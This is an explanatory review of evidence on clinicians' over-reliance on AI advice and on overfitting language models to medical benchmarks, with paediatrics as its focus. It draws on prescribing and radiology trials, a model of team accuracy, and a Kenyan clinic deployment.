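# Over-reliance on AI answers in clinical care and overfitting to medical benchmarks, with paediatrics as the main case

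## The two risks and the terms needed to follow them

Over-reliance on AI answers and overfitting to medical benchmarks are two ways in which a language model can fail patients while appearing to do well. Over-reliance happens in the clinic, when a doctor or nurse accepts a wrong answer. Overfitting happens earlier, when developers raise a model's score on a medical test without making it more useful to patients. In *PediatricsMQA*, Bahaj, Fadi and colleagues (2025) presented a public set of exam-style questions about children's medicine, which they built because the tests in common use lean towards adults. Besides a risk to privacy, their "Broader Impact" statement warns of over-reliance on language models, and on related models that also take images, in care where a mistake can hurt a patient. It adds that optimising models for PediatricsMQA could lead to overfitting and leave those models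 less effective with real children.

They gave each risk about one sentence and measured neither. Their experiments scored models' answers, but didn't have clinicians take advice from a model or tune a model to the questions.

### What clinicians consult

A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Developers then train it further to answer questions. This training does not guarantee that an answer is true, and a wrong dose reads as fluently as a correct one.

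The simplest way for a doctor to consult an AI model is to type a question in ordinary language into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and read the reply. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a survey of hospital doctors, notes that such tools are not restricted to any well-defined task, so a doctor can ask the same chatbot about a rash, a drug interaction or a letter to an insurer.

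Medical search tools are narrower. The dominant one in the United States is OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence*, a product review for health librarians by Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), describes it as a search aid that takes clinical questions, including patient details, and returns an answer with references. American clinicians sign up with their federal provider number. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports that the core product is free to them because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it. Doctors often adopt such tools without going through their hospital's IT department, according to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), so a hospital committee may not have vetted the tool.

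Decision support is software that advises a clinician on diagnosis, tests or treatment but leaves the decision to the clinician. Its oldest form is the alert inside the patient's electronic record. When a clinician enters a prescription, the software checks it and shows an unrequested warning. A language model can do similar work by reading the notes and flagging a likely mistake.

The largest count of users so far, published in JAMA by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues on October 15, 2026, covers only OpenEvidence. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions, especially about treatment and management, made up 51.9% of the queries, and diagnosis made up 13.9%. *When the answer will be there* (2026), on the blog Nonalgorithmic, reports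 that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, perhaps partly because emergency doctors treat every kind of illness. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study has no data on whether the answers were right or whether patients fared better.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is broader and covers every kind of AI. Of the doctors who answered the question on use, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice. The headline figure of 81% also includes those who were unsure which applications their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. In both sources, doctors use these tools more to find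 out what medicine recommends than to help diagnose a disease.

### Relying too much and too little

*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's wrong answer when the clinician's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. For example, a doctor asks a model for a toddler's amoxicillin dose, the model gives the total daily amount as the amount for each dose, and the doctor prescribes it without checking the formulary.

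*Under-reliance* is the opposite mistake, rejecting or ignoring a model's answer when it is right. For example, a child has had a fever for five days, with red eyes, a rash and cracked lips. The model correctly suggests Kawasaki disease, an inflammation that can damage the heart's arteries, but the doctor dismisses this, diagnoses a virus and sends the child home.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It is a disposition, whereas over-reliance is an event. A nurse who believes the software's "normal" reading of a chest X-ray over her patient's laboured breathing shows automation bias, and if the reading is wrong, she has over-relied on the software.

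*Calibrated reliance* means accepting advice to the degree that it is likely to be right in the case at hand. A paediatrician might accept a model's answer on the standard vaccination schedule but still look up a dose for a premature baby.

Automation researchers also divide the resulting errors into two types. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, the clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of commission errors in real care. Clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no wrong advice to find afterwards. For example, a chatbot's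 list of possible causes may contain nothing false but leave out meningitis, and a doctor who considers only the listed causes will miss it.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) produced both kinds of error in one experiment, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. It was a seeded-error trial, in which researchers plant known mistakes in the advice to see how many participants accept them. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's drug list included one medicine that the patient should not have. The software flagged the dangerous drug for some patients, missed it and flagged a safe one for others, and checked nothing for the rest.

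| | No checking | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Good alerts prevented most of the mistakes, but the students did worse with bad alerts than with none. The researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had put a drug reference in the same system. The study was a simulation, though, and it tested pop-up warnings, not a language model.

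Practising doctors using a language model show a similar mixture. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. That gain is a reason not to keep doctors away from these tools. When doctors had been wrong and the model was right, they accepted the correction 64.3% of the time; the remaining cases are under-reliance. When doctors had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time, so they gave up a correct answer in roughly one case in three. The 64.6% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 51% to 78%.

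The same experiment shows why calibration differs from trust. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, doctors adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The citation moved them towards the model's answer whether or not it was correct. OpenEvidence supplies references with every reply.

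### What a benchmark score measures

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or cases with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. A typical paediatric item might read as follows (this one is invented):

> A four-week-old boy has vomited forcefully after every feed for three days. The vomit contains no bile, and he is hungry again straight afterwards. What is the most likely diagnosis?
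> (A) Reflux (B) Pyloric stenosis (C) Malrotation with a twisted bowel (D) Gastroenteritis

The answer is B, a thickening of the muscle at the stomach's outlet. The model gets one point or none for each item, and its score is the percentage of items it answers correctly.

*Benchmark overfitting* means gains on a benchmark that come from fitting its particular items, format or scoring and do not appear on new cases. For example, a model tuned on thousands of benchmark questions might learn to choose pyloric stenosis whenever a young baby vomits forcefully. It would then make the same choice for a baby whose forceful vomit is green, a sign of a possible twisted bowel, which needs a surgeon within hours.

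*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If the item above had circulated on a revision website, a model could answer B because its training text contained the question and answer, and its correct answer would not be evidence that it could assess a vomiting baby. Contamination can happen by accident. Bahaj and colleagues posted PediatricsMQA openly so that others could use it, so a developer gathering text from the web may collect it without knowing. Overfitting can also occur without contamination, when developers keep adjusting a model until it suits the style of a test whose items it never trained on.

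The usual protection is a *held-out test set*, a set of questions kept from everyone who trains or selects the model. For example, a children's hospital could write two hundred questions based on last winter's admissions and show them to no developer until the day of the test. Withholding only the answers gives partial protection. MedMCQA, a large benchmark of medical exam questions, has a test portion without published answers, so Bahaj and colleagues had to score their models on its validation portion.

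Keeping test items secret does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The item about the vomiting boy has low construct validity as a test of diagnosis if a model can reach B from the words "forcefully" and "no bile" alone, because in a clinic somebody first has to ask what colour the vomit is. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, states that where construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

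*Transfer* is how far performance on a test carries over to the setting where the model will be used. If a model correctly answers nine in ten written questions about vomiting babies, but is right only half the time when working from a tired parent's account and an incomplete chart, its performance transfers badly. A hospital can look for such a drop with a *silent trial*, in which it runs the model on live patient data while hiding the output from the people giving care.

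Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tried to put a number on transfer for MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, whose questions come from the American licensing exam. They matched each question to ten real patients' notes in which the doctor's plan involved the same drug or diagnosis. Then they estimated

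$$\alpha = P(\text{correct on the real case} \mid \text{correct on the matching MedQA question}).$$

If the exam predicted practice perfectly, α would be 1. GPT-4 answered 71% of the MedQA questions and 28% of the real cases correctly, and its α was 0.29. Knowing that GPT-4 had answered an exam question correctly therefore raised the estimated chance that it would be right about the matching patients by only one percentage point. Llama 3 scored lower on the exam questions, at 54%, but higher on the real cases, at 48%.

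The experiment was a proof of concept, and the models are now old. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its figure, and two patients who share a drug may have little else in common. The 0.29 is therefore not a fixed value. The experiment shows that the link between exam and practice has to be measured for each test and each use.

### Where the two risks meet

In September 2026 OpenEvidence's Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported the result and the company's release of three new models, free to American clinicians. Such a result gives doctors some reason to trust the product. Doctors say they want evidence of this general kind. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% rated validation of safety and efficacy as important to adopting an AI tool.

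Exam scores are a weak form of that evidence, but they are the most common. Alaa and colleagues reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, also write that evaluators have relied largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions. As an alternative, they assembled 620 questions that physicians had actually asked. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a commentary on the JAMA study from the French-language site Iamedicale, points out that doctors ask mostly about treatment, while most published evaluations concern diagnosis and licensing exams, so little is known about how reliable the tools are for choosing a drug or its dose.

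Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that OpenEvidence had given a dangerously high drug dose and misread research, according to the UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Such an error can reach a patient if the clinician doesn't check the answer, and clinicians are less likely to check a tool with a good record. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes how a generally reliable system can give a confident wrong answer on a case unlike those it learned from, and how a busy clinician who has stopped looking for errors then accepts it. Each step is ordinary, but the argument is conceptual and not based on a trial.

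Children closely fit that description of an unfamiliar case. The big medical benchmarks contain mostly adult material, so even a perfect score on one is weak evidence that a tool will answer correctly about a newborn. Meanwhile, clinicians have more and more reasons to trust the tools with children. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) announced in July that OpenEvidence would build the academy's recommendations and research into its answers. This may well improve the answers, but it also attaches the academy's name to answers that a family doctor who sees perhaps one sick newborn a month is poorly placed to check.

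## How clinicians come to accept wrong answers

A hypothetical family doctor sees perhaps one sick newborn a month. The latest is a three-week-old girl with a temperature of 38.3 °C and a runny nose, whose brother has a cold. The doctor describes her to a chatbot, which suggests a viral infection and gives a tidy paragraph of reasons. This answer is dangerous because a baby with meningitis or a bloodstream infection can look almost well, so any fever at three weeks calls for hospital tests.

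The doctor learned that rule in training. She would send the baby home only if she followed the chatbot's answer instead of the rule, skipped the check that would have reminded her of the rule, and had no reason from past experience to be wary of the chatbot. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time and with invented patients, though field studies in Kenya and Nigeria have examined AI advice in working clinics.

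### Advice that comes before an opinion

Decision support often shows a doctor a suggestion before she has thought about the case, whereas a doctor who asks a colleague for help has usually looked at the patient first. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) warn in *Do as AI say* that doctors who see the suggestion first may look for facts that confirm it instead of examining the case critically. For example, a doctor who has just read "viral infection" may focus on the patient's runny nose and the brother's cold. Psychologists call the influence of an initial suggestion *anchoring*, and the search for facts that fit it *confirmation bias*.

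Wrong AI suggestions can strongly influence even specialists, though experience offers some protection. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, the X-rays that screen for breast cancer, with an AI system's suggested rating beside each one. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong, while very experienced readers' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

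Giving doctors advice last can make it less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctor had a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis tends to keep it, whether the advice is good or bad. The order may matter less with newer tools. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors using AI did better than those using conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second.

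The form of the advice also matters. Doctors normally work from a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a picture quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

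When the AI listed possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation beside it was sound. They repeated the AI's error 25% to 31% of the time when it gave only a diagnosis, and 30% of the time when it gave step-by-step reasoning.

This result is surprising because a list of alternatives ought to keep a doctor's mind open. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that readers see five named options as a complete set, so they choose among them and stop searching for a sixth. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits older research on diagrams of possible faults, in which people were slow to notice a missing branch.

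### Fluent reasons and the cost of checking

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, and the reasons read well whether or not they are sound. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the harm.

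AI explanations may hurt novices more than they help them. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reported on a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations significantly lowered junior medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations gave no significant advantage over no explanation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a Nature Medicine study in which primary care doctors and laypeople judged images of skin, and explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

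The main contrary evidence comes from the radiologists. Those who read step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, whereas the bare diagnosis and the list of five brought no clear gain. They followed GPT-4 in more than 90% of the cases it got right and in only 30% of those it got wrong, probably because they could compare the reasoning with the scan. If the text describes a cyst with a calcified wall, a radiologist can look for the calcium. A junior student may not know what to look for, and a doctor typing a history into a chatbot has no scan to check the answer against.

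Their result needs some caution because the 30% figure comes from only four cases. GPT-4 was right in the other 16 when it reasoned in steps. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was also no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

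In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians resisted wrong advice far less often when they judged that a cited source supported it. Some may have found the source convincing because they already agreed with the model, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect the citation caused.

Checking an answer properly is slow. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's newsletter, divides the work into three tasks. The doctor first has to check whether the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them. She then has to judge whether the model interpreted them correctly, including whom each study excluded. Finally, she has to decide whether the conclusion follows from all the sources together and suits her patient.

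Opening a cited link takes a minute, but checking whether the source supports the advice can amount to answering the question from scratch. Suppose a chatbot advises a doctor about a feverish three-week-old baby and accurately quotes a real guideline, but the guideline covers children from three months to three years. The quotations will pass a quick check even though the advice is wrong for this baby. The doctor would catch the error only by reading the section on which children the guideline covers, and she used the chatbot to save the time that takes.

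Ashoo points out that if a doctor must read the studies and reach her own conclusion before she can trust the answer, it is unclear how much work the AI has saved. Most doctors will settle for spot checks, which are reasonable when errors are rare and easy to see, but neither condition is safe to assume. Ashoo reports a September 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and did no better when the stakes were higher. About 13% of them caught none. The encounters were simulated, and senior doctors might do better. Still, many plans for safe AI rely on a clinician to review the output, and AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality agency, warns that people are not always effective reviewers.

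### Outcomes that come late or never

Doctors could learn from experience which answers to distrust, but only if they find out what happened to their patients. If a feverish newborn gets worse the night after a doctor sends her home, her parents will probably take her to an emergency department, and the family doctor may hear about it weeks later or not at all. Bad advice also often does no harm. Most feverish newborns turn out to have a virus, so most of those whom a doctor wrongly sends home will recover, and each recovery makes the advice look sound.

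In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians the immediate feedback that clinics lack, and the physicians still followed a worthless AI. The researchers recruited physicians online for two experiments and analysed 105 in the first and 118 in the second. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

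The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

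| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians withheld the effective drug from many patients because of a false label. When the drug was useless, they believed the false label and also wrongly thought that the drug worked.

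The physicians missed some of the evidence because of their own treatment choices. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. In the second, seven in ten of these patients recovered whether or not they were treated, so a physician who treated most of them could mistake their recoveries for evidence that the drug worked. Similarly, a doctor who always follows an AI's advice rarely finds out what would have happened otherwise.

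In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability significantly predicted how they treated patients. Vinas and colleagues caution that these were stated opinions, which may differ from the habits that guide behaviour. Even so, doctors who describe themselves as sceptical can't assume that their scepticism will protect them from accepting wrong answers.

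The strongest reason for doubt is that the physicians knew nothing about the disease, the drug or the AI, whereas a paediatrician judging a familiar drug would have far more knowledge with which to question a false label. Medical training also teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have good reason not to, and Vinas and colleagues concede that some of this deference may have been sensible. The final ratings are harder to defend, because the physicians gave them after seeing 60 outcomes. The study also relied on participants' own reports that they were doctors, and only nine of those in the first experiment worked in paediatrics.

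Clinicians also cannot easily sense when advice has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, then ranked them again after using a chatbot. The rankings improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. This was a teaching pilot without a comparison group, so some students might have changed their rankings on a second look anyway. It supports only the narrow point that students could notice the AI's influence without being able to tell from that feeling whether it had helped.

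### When wrong advice outweighs right advice

Whether AI advice helps on balance depends on how often the model is right and on how well the clinician separates its good answers from its bad ones. A simple model makes the trade-off visible. Suppose that

- the AI model is right with probability *p*;
- the clinician alone is right with probability *h*;
- the clinician accepts right advice with probability *a* and wrong advice with probability *w*;
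- after rejecting advice, the clinician falls back on her own judgement and is right with probability *h*.

Then

$$\text{team accuracy} = p\,[a + (1-a)h] + (1-p)(1-w)h.$$

When the advice is right, the clinician succeeds by accepting it, or by rejecting it and reaching the right answer anyway. When the advice is wrong, she succeeds only if she rejects it and is right on her own. Subtracting *h*, her accuracy without the AI, leaves

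$$\text{gain from the AI} = p\,a\,(1-h) - (1-p)\,w\,h.$$

The positive part is the number of patients for whom the AI corrected a mistake the clinician would have made, and the negative part is the number for whom it misled her when she would have been right without it.

In an illustrative case, a clinician is right 75% of the time on her own (*h* = 0.75) and accepts 90% of the model's right advice (*a* = 0.9) and 60% of its wrong advice (*w* = 0.6). If the model is right 90% of the time, her accuracy with it rises to about 91%. Among 1,000 patients, its advice corrects about 203 of her wrong answers and leads her to abandon 45 right ones. If the model is right only 60% of the time, its advice corrects 135 answers and leads her to abandon 180 right ones, so her accuracy falls to about 71%, worse than when she works alone. She breaks even when the model is right about 67% of the time (*p*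 = 0.67).

The clinician behaves identically in both cases, so a habit that serves a doctor well with adults could hurt children. She may have learned to trust a tool on questions where it is right nine times in ten. If she then asks it about newborns, where it might be right only six times in ten, the same level of trust turns a large gain in accuracy into a loss. She would need to accept no more than 45% of the wrong advice, instead of the current 60%, just to match her unaided accuracy.

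In general, the AI breaks even when

$$p = \frac{wh}{wh + a(1-h)}.$$

If a clinician is as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice (*a* = *w*), this reduces to *p* = *h*, and she benefits only from a model more accurate than she is. A clinician who is good at spotting errors can benefit from a model less accurate than she is.

The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* accepted right and wrong advice at rates that suggest a model would have to be right about 57% of the time to break even. The threshold would be about 36% for answers without a supporting citation and about 67% for answers with one. The estimates behind these thresholds are imprecise, but they show how a feature that makes advice more persuasive can also raise the accuracy needed to break even.

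Many tools prevent far more errors than they cause. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, doctors used written scan reports to classify deposits in the neck arteries by type. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, junior doctors made their most common error in 21 readings instead of 88. In 33 of their 800 readings, or 4.1%, they had been right without the model and were wrong with it. Those 33 errors matter, but a hospital that looked only at them would reject a tool that reduced errors overall.

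Estimating *w* is hard because a doctor may give the same wrong answer as the AI without having followed it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) addressed this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* by hiding the AI's suggestions from doctors in some consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated adult patients, and the AI produced suggestions in all of them. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden, after statistical adjustment.

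Most of the apparent over-reliance was therefore coincidence. The case was hard, and the doctor and the software arrived at the same plausible but wrong diagnosis. If the condition with hidden suggestions shows how often doctors make the AI's mistake without seeing its suggestion, *w* was closer to 0.28 than to 0.56. The difference between the conditions was not statistically significant, so even 0.28 is uncertain. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Showing the suggestions also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%.

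These coincidences show the main weakness of the simple model, which assumes that *h* is the same in every case, when real cases differ in difficulty. If the doctor and the AI struggle with the same patients, wrong AI advice spoils fewer right answers, because the doctor would often have been wrong anyway, and right advice corrects fewer wrong ones. If they struggle with different patients, the AI can correct more of the doctor's errors but can also introduce more. For example, an experienced paediatrician may know the things about newborns that an AI trained mainly on adult medicine gets wrong. She is then best placed to catch its errors, but her accuracy also suffers most if she defers to it.

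Clinicians can also make a team less accurate by rejecting good advice. With the illustrative numbers, a team does worse than the model alone when the model is right more than about 92% of the time. Something similar happened in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, where GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its help. This is a reason to reduce *w* without reducing *a*, whereas a general warning to distrust AI would probably lower both.

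### The Qazi trial

If doctors over-rely on AI mainly because they don't understand it, teaching them how language models fail should fix the problem. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in which the researchers planted errors in some of the AI answers. All 44 had received such teaching in a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

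Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from vignettes, which are short written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, alongside ordinary medical resources. Twenty-two physicians, chosen at random, had access to error-free recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored each answer, without knowing which group it came from, on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

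The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

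These averages probably understate the effect of a single bad answer, because half of the vignettes in the flawed group came with good advice. If physicians in that group did as well on those vignettes as the other group did, they got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the vignettes with planted errors. Their 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from bad advice, but the trial can't show how much the training helped because every participant had taken it.

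The trial also lacked a group without any AI advice, and this limits what the 14 points mean. In the terms of the simple model, the gap between the two groups on a flawed vignette is

$$a(1-h) + wh.$$

The term *a*(1−*h*) represents help that the physicians with flawed advice missed, because they would have been wrong alone and correct advice would have put them right. Only *wh* is harm from the wrong advice itself. If the vignettes were hard and *h* was low, much of the gap could be missing help. Qazi and colleagues showed that doctors do worse with flawed advice than with good advice, but not that they would have been better off without ChatGPT. The older prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues did include a condition without software, and faulty alerts proved worse than none.

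### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, have a different objection. They accept that the flawed advice lowered the scores but dispute Qazi and colleagues' use of the term "automation bias" for the cause. In their view, the trial showed that bad information leads people to make more mistakes, as it ordinarily does. They argue that many of the same physicians would also have gone wrong if a respected colleague had given them a wrong diagnosis, and that nobody would have called that automation bias.

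The objection is right that the trial can't show physicians followed the advice *because* it came from a machine, since all of the advice came from ChatGPT. The finding is still evidence of over-reliance, because over-reliance does not depend on why physicians followed the advice.

The best remedy depends on the cause. If doctors give machines special authority, a hospital could try to change that belief, for instance by showing staff examples of the tool's failures. If they anchor on any plausible answer they read, having them write down their own diagnosis before they see anyone else's would help more. Even if the psychology is the same for both sources, a colleague's mistake usually misleads one doctor, while a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands.

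A third group would settle the question if its members read the same recommendations, with the same planted errors, but believed that a human specialist had written them. If they did as badly as the ChatGPT group, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If they resisted the errors more often, the AI label would be partly responsible for the ChatGPT group's poor results. The text would have to be identical, because a human colleague might otherwise write less fluently or admit more doubt. The trial's registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*, provides for only two groups, one with errors and one without.

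Gaube and colleagues had already run this comparison with chest X-rays. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine eight cases each, with written diagnostic advice that was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had written all of the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

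Wrong advice made doctors much less accurate under both labels. Radiologists' accuracy was about 40% higher with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors' was about 38% higher. The label made no significant difference to either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much. As with the physicians in the Vinas experiments, their opinions about AI didn't show in their decisions.

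Individual doctors varied a great deal. About 42% of the internal and emergency doctors gave a wrong diagnosis in both of the cases with inaccurate advice, while 17% got both right. For radiologists, both figures were 28%. Each doctor saw only two such cases, so some of this variation must be luck. The doctors also felt less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so some evidently had doubts and followed the advice anyway.

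This is good evidence for Zwaan and colleagues' view, but not proof, because the estimate for the internal and emergency doctors is still compatible with a modest difference. The label did matter in a later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. All of the advice in that experiment was correct, and physicians were more accurate when they believed it came from an AI. They may therefore trust advice somewhat more when it comes from an AI, until they see the AI make mistakes.

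The Vinas experiments support the same conclusion as the X-ray study, but less firmly, because they had no group that believed a human had classified the patients. The same researchers had found the same pattern in 2025, when they ran the task with ordinary internet users and did not stress that an AI had done the classifying. Any authoritative label may therefore be enough to produce the pattern. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also differed in their participants.

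Nobody appears to have run the decisive test with a language model's written answers. The X-ray study is only a partial substitute, because its participants read fixed advice about an image they could inspect themselves. A chatbot replies to the doctor's own question, gives reasons for its answers and responds to follow-up questions. A doctor might trust such a reply more or less than the same words from a colleague.

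Errors of omission are also harder to explain as the ordinary effect of wrong information. The students in the prescribing experiment missed dangerous drugs more often when the software failed to flag them than when no software was checking. They had been given no false statement, but apparently checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking too. A pharmacist who had promised to review every prescription might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

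## What happens when models advise clinicians in working clinics

Trials that deliberately insert errors into a model's advice show how clinicians handle wrong advice, but not how often it comes up in ordinary work or whether it harms anyone. In a clinic, the clinician can question and examine the patient, but the notes are often incomplete and other patients may be waiting. Much of the evidence from working clinics comes from Kenya, where a language model has commented on clinicians' notes at one chain of clinics since February 2024.

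### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi and records more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of training and a supervised year of practice. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, the patients range from two-day-old babies to elderly people.

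Penda's software, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first version, the officer pressed a button to ask for advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025 and which needs no request. Whenever the officer finishes an important field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to the model, with instructions that summarise local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

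- green, a tick, means that it found no problem;
- yellow, a ringing bell, marks a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore;
- red, a pop-up, marks a serious concern that the officer must read and acknowledge before continuing.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red alerts for so many gaps in the patient's history that officers might have started ignoring them, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

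NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which the software worked as intended. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The software displayed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri believes she would have sent him home without the alert.

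### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Independent physicians checked notes from the visits for errors. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the software, about a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error.

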